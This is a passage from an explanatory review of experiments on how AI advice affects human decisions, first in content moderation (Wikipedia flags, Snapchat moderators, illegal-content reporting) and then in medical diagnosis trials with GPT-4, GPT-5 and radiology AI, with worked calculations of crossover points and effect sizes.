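measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − *e*) + (1 − true accuracy) × *e*

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a moderator whose accuracy improves from 80% to 83% appears to improve from 74% to 76.4%. The problem is worse when the AI and the labels share the same errors. If the company trained its AI on labels from the same people who supply the ground truth, the AI is marked correct when it repeats their mistakes, and a moderator who rightly overrules it is marked wrong.

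The people being scored sometimes know the policy better than the people who labeled the data. Calabrese and colleagues scored professional moderators' decisions against labels from crowd workers, and individual moderators' scores ranged from 73% to 92%. They note that platforms normally treat moderators' decisions as the ground truth. A low score could mean that the moderator was wrong or that the crowd workers were.

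Policies also change, so a label is valid only for one version of the policy. If a company bans a slogan in March, a post containing it that was acceptable in February breaks the rules in April. Tonneau and colleagues used Twitter's rules in force on the day of the tweets. A new rule may also change how much AI helps. Calabrese and colleagues expected explanations to make less difference to moderators who know a policy by heart than to people who have only just learned it.

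The two kinds of error also harm different people. A wrongful removal silences the author, while a wrongful approval leaves up a post that may threaten or insult somebody else. A single accuracy figure combines these errors, so it doesn't distinguish between the two harms.

### One suggestion, or arguments for and against several

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content, and users must explain why they think it is illegal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help ordinary people make such reports. The researchers showed 450 people in Germany a simulated feed of 12 posts. Ten were harmless, and the other two were versions of one of four offences under German law, which were displaying a banned symbol, inciting crime, inciting hatred and selling drugs. To report a post, participants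 chose a legal provision from a list modelled on Facebook's form, gave reasons and recommended an action, such as removal.

The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to each of three conditions. One group worked without AI. Another saw a single provision highlighted, with a short reason. The third group saw no highlighted answer but could read arguments for and against several provisions, a form of help that the researcher Tim Miller proposed in 2023 and called "evaluative AI". Each person with AI got right advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. For people who saw arguments, wrong advice meant that an incorrect provision had the stronger supporting arguments.

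| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen, AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision chosen, AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time, AI right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Severe action chosen after an overly broad suggestion | 81.5% | 91.7% |

Arguments made people much better at coping with wrong advice, and perhaps slightly worse at using right advice. Which design is better overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong on a share *e* of posts, the expected accuracies are:

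- One suggestion = 86.7 − 40.7*e*
- Arguments for and against = 82.0 − 8.0*e*

The single suggestion and the arguments do equally well when *e* = 4.7 ÷ 32.7, or about 14%. The single suggestion does better if the AI is wrong on 5% of posts (84.7% versus 81.6%), and the arguments do better if it is wrong on 30% (79.6% versus 74.5%).

The 14% is a rough estimate, because the 4.7-point gap on right advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). With 150 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 points in favour of the single suggestion to 3 or 4 points in favour of the arguments. A 13-point gap would move the crossing point to just over 30%, while a gap in favour of the arguments would make them better at every error rate. The researchers also tested whether the two designs were equivalent to within five points when the AI was right, and could not show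 that they were.

The crossing point also depends on the kind of error. Some wrong provisions were close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred, some were too broad, and some were irrelevant, such as a law on privacy in photographs. Arguments helped most when the wrong provision was close, raising the odds of a correct choice about elevenfold. For irrelevant provisions, the paper's odds ratios imply almost no advantage (10.96 × 0.07 ≈ 0.8), probably because people could see without the arguments that the suggestion was absurd.

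These results do not necessarily conflict with Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, in which two opposing write-ups produced the lowest accuracy of nine forms of help. Those write-ups argued equally for both answers, whereas the arguments here favoured one provision. Participants here could tell which provision the AI favoured and also read objections to it.

Sekwenz and colleagues tested accuracy only by comparing the two AI groups with each other, so their tests can't show whether either form of help is better than none. That depends on how accurate people are without AI and how often the AI is wrong. If people without AI chose the right provision 80% of the time, the single suggestion would help only if the AI were wrong on fewer than 16% of posts, and the arguments only if it were wrong on fewer than 25%. If people without AI were right 85% of the time, the arguments wouldn't help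 at any AI error rate.

Two trained coders rated the quality of people's reasons in all three groups from 1 to 5, on matters such as whether they covered every element of the offence. The researchers found no reliable differences between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, a single suggestion can make people's reasons worse than those of people without AI, but in the paper's own estimates they were slightly better. Better choices were not accompanied by better reasons, perhaps because the form already required everyone to mark the elements of the offence and quote evidence.

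When the AI was right, the median decision took 32 seconds longer with arguments than with a single suggestion, though the evidence for a real difference is borderline (p = 0.064 in one test and 0.0498 in another). After an overly broad suggestion, people who saw arguments chose severe actions, such as removal or suspension, somewhat more often, but this difference was not significant. The paper calls such choices "over-removal", which is debatable because the posts were illegal. The study also can't show how AI affects reports of lawful posts. The researchers recruited 489 people and excluded 39, some for technical problems and others for reporting the harmless posts.

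### Professional moderators

Calabrese and colleagues tested whether explanations make experienced moderators faster. They recruited 25 moderators from Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 posts, most of them hateful. Each moderator saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with a structured explanation. The structured explanation marked the relevant words in the post and what they contributed, such as naming the target or comparing the target to an animal.

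The experiment is a good model for comparing displays. No moderator saw the same post twice. Different moderators started with different displays, and each block of 800 posts appeared equally often with each display, so an easy block could not make one display look better than the others. The researchers discarded the first 20 posts of each block, while moderators were getting used to the screen.

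Without explanations, moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. The general rule did not change that time, but structured explanations cut it by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%. In seven hours of uninterrupted work, that would let a moderator review about 1,500 posts instead of 1,390. Accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation.

The effect varied widely between moderators. With structured explanations, 36% of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, 52% did not change and 12% became slower. All of those who slowed down had seen the structured explanations first, and nearly half of all the moderators later said that the posts differed from their usual work. Those who slowed down may have needed time to adjust. If so, the saving could be larger for moderators who are used to such posts.

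The explanations came from human annotators, because the best published model at the time scored only 53% on a standard measure. The researchers planted errors by including 10% of posts that broke no rule and another 10% that did break one but came with a wrong explanation. Moderators' accuracy did not fall significantly even on these posts, which is encouraging because the result covers about 2,000 decisions on harmless posts for each display. However, the researchers edited the planted errors to make them less obvious, so a real model's mistakes might be easier or harder to catch. A company would have to repeat the test with its own model before relying on the 7.4%.

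In a survey after the experiment, 84% of the moderators preferred structured explanations, and 60% said they had used them consistently. Only 8% said they had used the general rule consistently, and most had looked at it only when in doubt. The moderators' preferences matched the measured benefit, at least for the group as a whole.

### Rules that set where the AI may act

Even a faster moderator has to look at every post. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested letting people decide in advance where an AI may act by itself. They had once used a version of their AI to report comments as toxic on a Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless ones.

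In the experiment, 240 crowd workers searched a collection of comments and chose at least ten keywords. For most participants, the system reported a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the AI classed it as toxic. A comparison group had no AI and wrote rules that reported every comment with a keyword, as Reddit's volunteers can. Participants thus divided cases by content, whereas Jain and colleagues had divided them by the AI's confidence.

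The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On comments from Wikipedia, the source of the AI's training data, keywords combined with the AI were more precise than either alone. The AI was especially useful with ordinary words. A rule that reports every comment containing "you" would be too imprecise to use, but the AI could usually identify when the word was part of an attack.

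On Reddit comments, which were unfamiliar to the AI, the combination was more precise than the AI alone but no better than keywords alone. Some participants saw a list of the words the AI relied on most, and their rules together were less precise than those of the group without AI (p = 0.004). The list may have led them to choose a swear word that was a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but often appeared in harmless Reddit comments. The list also helped people write rules faster, so measuring only speed would have missed the loss of precision.

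High precision does not mean that the rules catch much of the abuse. Comments without a keyword stay up, and a rule that covers only the most blatant insults can be very precise and still miss nearly everything else. The result on Wikipedia comments is therefore synergy only in the quality of reports. Lai and colleagues also calculated a reward that takes volume into account:

reward = toxic comments reported − harmless comments reported

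Under this scoring, one wrongful report cancels out one correct report. A set of rules that reports 100 toxic comments and 50 harmless ones scores 50. If each wrongful report did three times as much harm as a correct one did good, the same rules would score −50, and reporting nothing would be better.

### Flags on Wikipedia

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) used public records from 23 language editions of Wikipedia to observe moderators in their daily work, which none of these experiments did. A machine-learning system called ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that the edit is damaging. Editors who switch on a tool called RCFilters see coloured flags beside edits that score above certain thresholds. The flags are labelled "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" and "very likely damaging".

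Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would show little about the flags, because flagged edits are worse on average. But an edit that scores just above a threshold is almost the same as one that scores just below it, except that it has a flag. If editors reverse the flagged one much more often, the flag is probably the cause. This method is called regression discontinuity. TeBlunthuis and colleagues took edits within 0.03 of each threshold and fitted this model:

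log-odds of reversal = baseline for that language edition + slope × distance from the threshold + τ if flagged

The slope accounts for edits with higher scores being somewhat worse, and in the full model it can differ on the two sides of the threshold. The jump at the threshold, τ, is the effect of the flag. For the "maybe damaging" flag, τ was 1.23, which means the flag multiplied the odds of reversal by about 3.4.

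| Editors | Threshold | Edits reversed just below | Edits reversed just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| All | Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| All | Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |
| Without an account | Likely damaging | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| With an account | Likely damaging | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Without a profile page | Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 18.1% |
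| With a profile page | Maybe damaging | 4.0% | 7.4% |

The flags had a very large effect. Around the lowest threshold, a tiny difference in score made reversal about three times as likely.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also asked whether flags make moderation fairer. Editors tend to scrutinise changes by people without an account, who more often cause damage, and may overlook similar damage by registered users. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, editors reversed changes by people without an account 18 percentage points more often than those by registered users. Just above it, the gap was about six points. Flags narrowed the gap by increasing reversals for both groups, but more for registered users. At the highest threshold, however, flags increased the odds of reversal more for people without an account.

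The "maybe damaging" flag had the opposite effect for registered users without a profile page, who are often newcomers. It widened the gap between them and other registered users from under two points to nearly 11. Earlier research found that newcomers often leave after such reversals. A platform that checked only one of these comparisons could wrongly conclude that flags make moderation fairer, or less fair, for everyone.

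To judge whether the reversals were justified, the researchers counted how often a third editor undid one. When the original edit came from someone without an account, third editors undid 3.08% of reversals just below the "likely damaging" threshold and 2.81% just above it. The researchers take the decrease as a sign of fairer decisions. But editors also reversed 50.2% of these edits just above the threshold, compared with 33.5% just below it. Multiplying the two rates gives about 10 undone reversals per 1,000 edits just below the threshold and about 14 just above it. By this measure, edits just above the threshold were more likely to be mistakenly reversed, even though each reversal was slightly less likely to be a mistake. A third editor who sees the flag may also be less willing to restore the edit, which would make reversals of flagged edits seem more justified than they are.

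Regression discontinuity gives good evidence of cause and effect without an experiment if two conditions hold. The first is that editors cannot adjust their scores to stay just below a threshold, which is probably true here. The second is that nothing else changes at the threshold. This is doubtful for the "very likely damaging" threshold, because on some editions bots automatically reverse edits above it.

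The method does not show whether the flags improved moderation as a whole. Editors have limited time, so the flags may have drawn their attention away from edits just below the threshold. The jump would then appear even if the total number of reversals stayed the same. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare Wikipedia before and after the tool's introduction, but reversal rates varied too much over time. The estimates also apply only near the thresholds. An edit that scored far above a threshold might have been reversed without a flag.

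### How much hate speech reviewers can reach

Flags help only if somebody has time to look at the flagged posts. Tonneau and colleagues simulated how much hate speech Twitter's reviewers could have caught on one day in September 2022. None of the AI models they tested, including GPT-5.1, could remove most hateful tweets without also removing many harmless ones. But the models could rank tweets well enough to tell reviewers where to look first: about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. In the simulation, reviewers therefore work down a list, ordered by the AI's score and by how many people have already liked, shared or answered each tweet. The number they reach is

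tweets reviewed per day = moderators × 100 per hour × 8 hours ÷ 3 reviewers per tweet

so 300 moderators can review 80,000 tweets a day. With the staff numbers that the company reported in 2023, reviewers would have prevented 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. They would have prevented a meaningful share in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is the number of reviewers, not the technology.

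The simulation assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they reach, and that the platform removes it before more people see it. Each tweet gets three reviews to make the first assumption more reasonable, but the annotators' kappa was 0.50, so three reviewers would probably often disagree. The simulation also uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to help rank tweets and to measure success, so the true benefit could be smaller if later engagement follows a different pattern. Other assumptions understate the benefit. For example, reviewers would reach three times as many tweets if they reviewed each one only once.

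The simulation shows what reviewers' queue might look like, but it provides no evidence about how the AI's ranking affects their judgement, because no person made a decision in it. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so 100,000 tweets would contain about 290 hateful ones, with about 145 of them among the 3,200 that the AI ranked highest. Roughly one in 22 of the tweets in that queue would be hateful, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right about 95% of the time. In the Snapchat experiment, 90% of posts broke the rules. Moderators may behave quite differently when violations are rare than when they are common, so a company should test its AI on the mix of posts that its own moderators see.

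### An evaluation design for a moderation team

Suppose a company with 24 moderators wants to choose between giving them no AI advice, a single suggested label with a reason, or arguments for and against removal. It could start by drawing 3,000 posts at random from the moderators' queue and choosing one version of the policy to use throughout the study. Three senior moderators, ideally none of whom supplied labels for the AI's training, then label every post independently without seeing the AI's output. At a minute per post, this takes each moderator 50 hours and may well be the largest expense. If they disagree about a post, they discuss it and settle on a label, but the company marks the post as contested and reports the results with and without such posts.

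Each moderator judges 750 of the posts, 250 with each display, and never sees a post twice. The company rotates the order of the displays and which posts appear with each, as Calabrese and colleagues did. At 18 seconds per post, the test takes each moderator about four hours, or somewhat longer if the arguments slow them down. It produces 18,000 decisions, two on every post with each display. If the AI is wrong on 15% of posts, 900 of the decisions with each display are on those posts. A difference between two displays on those posts would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and more once the analysis allows for differences between moderators and between posts.

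The company also scores the AI's own labels, so that it can check for synergy as well as augmentation. It reports wrongful removals and wrongful approvals separately, for posts where the AI is right and posts where it is wrong, and for different groups of users. Suppose that, per 1,000 posts, moderators make 60 wrongful removals and 40 wrongful approvals with the single label, and 40 wrongful removals and 55 wrongful approvals with the arguments. If a wrongful approval does *w* times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the harms are equal when

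60 + 40*w* = 40 + 55*w*

which gives *w* ≈ 1.3. The arguments make fewer errors in total, but the single label does less harm if a wrongful approval is more than 1.3 times as bad. Managers may find it easier to say which side of 1.3 they are on than to agree on an exact value, and they may answer differently for spam and for threats.

Four hours is too short to show whether moderators stop checking the AI's advice once they are used to it. After choosing a display, the company could switch it off during randomly selected shifts for several months. If it is off for whole shifts rather than single posts, the comparison also captures any attention that advice on some posts takes away from others. Every week, the senior moderators would label a random sample of removed and approved posts without seeing the earlier decision. They would also label some posts that neither users nor the AI had flagged,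 because violations among those never reach the queue. If the policy changes, the company would score each decision under the rules in force when the moderator made it, and compare shifts with and without advice separately before and after the change.

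## Trials with doctors and patients on written cases

Hospitals have limited room to experiment on patients, so many trials of AI help in medicine use written cases. Researchers summarise a patient's history, examination and test results, often from a real record, and ask participants for a diagnosis or a treatment plan. They randomly assign participants to use either an AI or their normal resources, such as medical reference sites and search engines. Experts then score the answers without knowing which group they came from, or researchers check them against a known diagnosis. Researchers can also give the same cases to the AI alone, so that they can test for synergy as well as augmentation.

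### Two trials of GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to diagnose up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the doctors could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

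For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. The estimated difference of 2 points had a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, based on only 18 answers, three for each case. Its estimated lead of 16 points over the doctors without the chatbot could plausibly be as small as 2 or as large as 30.

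The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points, so the total mostly measured how well doctors explained their reasoning. The odds that the final diagnosis was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with the chatbot (interval 0.9 to 4.0). This estimate is too uncertain to show a benefit, but more accurate final diagnoses could have had little effect on the total score.

Much the same team ran an overlapping trial on treatment decisions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025). Its 92 doctors answered open questions about five cases that had no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a lump in a patient's lung might order a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, or only repeat scans if the patient has little time to live. A panel of experts listed the acceptable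 points for each case, and a doctor's score was the share of those points they covered.

Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, doctors without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. Adjusted for differences between doctors and between cases, the gain from using GPT-4 was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), which is augmentation. The assisted doctors roughly matched GPT-4 alone, but its score came from only 25 answers, so its true score could be anywhere from 9 points above theirs to 7 points below.

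### Why the two results differ

The treatment trial gives some evidence that chatbots help doctors with diagnosis as well as treatment. It included some diagnostic questions, and the chatbot's help raised scores on those by 12 points, compared with 6 on questions about management.

Prompts probably explain part of the gap in the diagnosis trial. The researchers refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone over several attempts and pasted in the full case with the questions. The doctors received no training and wrote their own prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used a chatbot once or never. The 92% therefore shows how well GPT-4 could do when practised users wrote the prompt. However, the researchers also wrote the prompts for GPT-4 alone in the treatment trial, where the assisted doctors did about as well as the chatbot. Those doctors had basic instruction and technical support, which may have helped, but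 neither trial varied the prompts or the training.

The scoring in the treatment trial may have favoured doctors who used the chatbot. Graders gave credit for acceptable points and deducted nothing for wrong ones, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that doctors with the chatbot may have scored higher just by writing more. These doctors also spent longer on each case, an average of 802 seconds compared with 690. If the doctors without AI had kept earning points at their usual rate for the extra time, they would have scored about 41.5%, closing most of the gap with the chatbot group's 43.0%. That estimate is likely too high, since the easiest points probably come first. Still, a fairer test would give both groups the same time on each case.

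The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the diagnosis trial tested none of the explanations proposed for its result, including poor prompts and doctors' attachment to their first idea. Later trials provide some evidence on both.

### Members of the public

Patients also use chatbots, and they know less than doctors about which details matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they would normally use. Each person read a short description of someone's symptoms, then named conditions that might explain them and said how urgently the person needed care. Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than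 the control group. They also did no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, which the models alone chose only 56% of the time.

Some people left out important symptoms, so the model had an incomplete description. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations. Of the 60 percentage points lost, about 25 were therefore lost before the model answered, and about 35 afterwards, when people failed to pick out the relevant condition or include it in their own answer. The models often suggested several conditions, some of them irrelevant, and users had little basis for choosing between them.

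Improving the model's medical knowledge would do little to reduce either loss. Questions about missing symptoms might reduce the first, and a clear final recommendation might reduce the second. Developers would need to test such changes with real people, because Bean and colleagues found that conversations with simulated patients did not predict how people would fail.

### When nobody has to write a prompt

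In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult cases of kidney disease. The AI group followed the two-step design, using suggestions GPT-5 had produced in advance. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the clinician's top three. Clinicians without AI were right 37.2% of the time, clinicians with AI 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone 77.1%.

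The gain of 20 points is much larger than in the 2024 diagnosis trial, but the control group had no other resources to consult. The remaining gap of 20 points is more informative, because these clinicians did not have to write prompts and so poor prompts cannot explain it. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, they corrected the answer in only 85 of 178 cases (48%). Many under-relied on the AI, as clinicians did in several of the earlier two-step datasets.

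In the trial, only 1 of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but this may understate how often wrong advice did harm. The 69 appears to include all right first answers, even those that GPT-5 agreed with. The rate should be calculated only from right answers that were followed by wrong advice, and there may have been few of those. If there were ten, for example, the rate of harm would be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 69.

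Clinicians in the AI group got 25.4% of their first answers right, 12 percentage points below the control group. The gap might be due to chance, the control group's greater experience (a median of 15 years against 10), or the lower effort that people sometimes put into first answers in a two-step design. With AI assistance, clinicians gained 32 points over their own first answers and 20 points over the control group. The 20-point gain is the better estimate because it doesn't depend on the AI group's first answers.

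Before-and-after studies are hard to interpret because doctors may improve just by looking at a case a second time. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases and then saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Gains this large are unlikely to come from a second look alone, but the study had no group that answered twice without AI.

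### Redesigned workflows

Because the 2024 result was disappointing, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) changed how doctors and the chatbot worked together in *From Tool to Teammate*. They used the same cases and 19-point scoring. A facilitator first showed the 70 doctors how to paste the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. Doctors in the other group answered first and pasted in their answers with the case. The AI then gave its own view and summarised where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

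Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The 75% comparison figure comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI second, so it has the same weakness as the orthopaedic study. But it is close to the 74% that unaided doctors scored on these cases in 2024, which suggests that the doctors in this trial did not reduce their effort much. The only randomised comparison was between the two workflows, and the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

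The table compares these trials by the share of the gap between unaided people and the AI that assistance closed:

share of gap closed = (assisted score − unaided score) ÷ (AI alone − unaided score)

| Trial | Unaided | Assisted | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
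| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |

The AI-alone score in the last two rows is a range because the paper gives 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results. None of the trials found synergy. The shares are rough, especially the 91%, because the gap it is based on was only 8 points and could have been close to zero. Even so, doctors in the redesigned workflows came much closer to the AI's score than doctors who worked on the same cases with an ordinary chatbot. The facilitator's demonstration, the custom instructions and a later version of GPT-4 could each have contributed.

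The workflow in which the AI went second also had a flaw. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but its list still showed signs of following them. If the AI repeats a doctor's mistake, the doctor may take this as confirmation. It would be safer to give the AI the doctor's answers only after it has finished its analysis.

Training may matter as much as the workflow. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors in a lower-middle-income country first took a course on using AI. They scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% for doctors without one. The trial does not separate the effect of the course from the effect of the model, because no group used the model without taking the course.

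Results from other recent trials vary in how much AI helped. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that 34 students with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 without one. In one case, none of the unaided students was right, which left a lot of room for improvement. By contrast, RheumNow reported in September 2026 on a trial of Prof. Valmed, a medical AI tool, that found no gain in accuracy. Doctors with the tool took 94 seconds per diagnosis instead of 206, but they were more confident than their accuracy justified, and exploratory analyses suggested that they often over-relied on the tool. The time saved could still be valuable if accuracy didn't fall, though overconfidence might discourage doctors from seeking a second opinion.

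### AI predictions and clinical history in radiology

Doctors may add something to an AI if they have information about the patient that the AI lacks. To test this, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each medical condition.

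Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored each answer by how closely it agreed with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, who saw the X-ray and the history. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing the clinical history reduced the participants' average error by a statistically significant 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly reduce their average error.

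The average includes both gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist would otherwise have been unsure. They made decisions worse when the AI was uncertain, and when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent. An ideal user would never do worse with extra information, so the radiologists must have been combining the predictions badly with their own judgment.

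Agarwal and colleagues describe how they combined it with a model based on odds:

log-odds after advice = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log-odds before advice

An ideal user has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to them. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (*b* < *d*). They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

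Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by four. If the radiologist treats all of this evidence as new but gives it half the proper weight (*b* = 0.5), the odds double to 1 to 2, or 33%. The best estimate depends on how much of the evidence the radiologist had already noticed:

| Share of the AI's evidence already noticed | Best estimate | Radiologist's estimate |
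|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 33% |
| Half | 33% | 33% |
| None | 50% | 33% |

Radiologists react too much when the AI repeats what they already saw and too little when it finds something new. Telling them to trust the AI more would reduce the second error but worsen the first. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to tell these situations apart, it is best to leave most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and to give few to a radiologist with AI help.

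The experiment used an older academic image classifier, so its results may not apply to systems that also read the clinical history. Those systems would remove part of the radiologist's advantage. They might also make double counting worse by increasing the overlap between the radiologist's evidence and the AI's.

### Wrong labels and contrary outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn to discount a faulty AI when they see what happens to their patients. In two experiments, 223 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly,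 in both groups.

| | Drug works: "high" label | Drug works: "low" label | Drug useless: "high" label | Drug useless: "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

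Physicians treated patients with the "high" label far more often and rated the drug as more effective for them. When the drug worked, the average physician left about ten more patients untreated in the "low" group than in the "high" group. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this meant about five fewer recoveries. When the drug was useless, physicians still gave it a middling or high rating.

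Following the labels also limited what physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three "high" patients untreated on average, too few to judge how often such patients recovered without treatment. But a shortage of untreated patients doesn't explain the ratings for "low" patients in the second experiment. Physicians treated about 11 of these patients and left 19 untreated. About 70% of each group recovered, yet the average rating was 47 instead of zero.

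Some physicians may have misunderstood the rating. The correct answer was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, but in both experiments the ratings for "high" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. A physician who took "effectiveness" to mean that percentage would give such a rating even after watching the outcomes carefully. This misunderstanding would not explain the lower ratings for "low" patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

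The physicians reasonably deferred to the labels at first, since they knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was faulty. Vinas and colleagues accept this but argue that the outcomes should have changed the physicians' minds. No group saw the same labels from another source, so the experiments do not show whether the physicians deferred because the labels came from an AI. In the team's earlier study, members of the public made similar mistakes when the instructions did not attribute the labels to an AI. The problem may therefore be that people learn poorly from outcomes once they have a plausible label. This would also affect a hospital that relied on its doctors to notice when an AI was wrong.

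### Pooled results for doctors using language models

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies published up to June 2025, with 498 physicians. Help from a language model improved diagnosis by a Hedges' *g* of 0.20 (interval 0.12 to 0.29). Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports an update to June 2026 that covers 42 studies and 101 results. The average was almost the same, 0.22, with a narrower interval of 0.18 to 0.27.

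An effect of 0.22 is small. With the standard deviation of 16.2 points assumed in planning the 2024 diagnosis trial's sample size, it would be a gain of about 3.6 points. Vaccaro and colleagues found a much larger average gain over people alone across many kinds of task, above 0.5 in both of their analyses. The difference may be partly because doctors in the control groups often had good reference tools, whereas many laboratory participants had no help.

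The narrow interval shows that the average gain is fairly certain, but it doesn't show that most doctors would gain about this much. Results varied widely between medical fields and between models, and the trials described here range from no clear gain to a gain of more than 20 points. The format of the advice may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which a model's standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

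The pooled figure measures only augmentation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed studies that tested doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI, and found that doctors with AI did not consistently beat AI alone. The models are also changing faster than the trials. The newest general-purpose models named in these trials, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. A better model should raise the AI-alone score, but the kidney trial suggests that doctors may reject many of its additional correct answers.

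### What written cases leave out

The person who writes a case has already done part of the doctor's job by interviewing the patient, choosing which tests to run and removing most of the irrelevant detail. A real patient may mention the most important symptom last, or not at all, and the record may be incomplete or contradictory. Prepared cases therefore probably overstate the AI's ability more than the doctor's, because the AI receives everything it needs in a form it handles well. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models were much less accurate when ordinary people had to supply the facts.

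Researchers can restore some of this work by having doctors interview actors or simulated patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that helped doctors during simulated consultations. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the AI and 65% without it. The adjusted gain was 12.3 points, or about one more correct diagnosis for every eight consultations, with an interval from 2.7 to 22.6 points. The AI therefore still helped in a more realistic setting, although the researchers had chosen the simulated patients' conditions.

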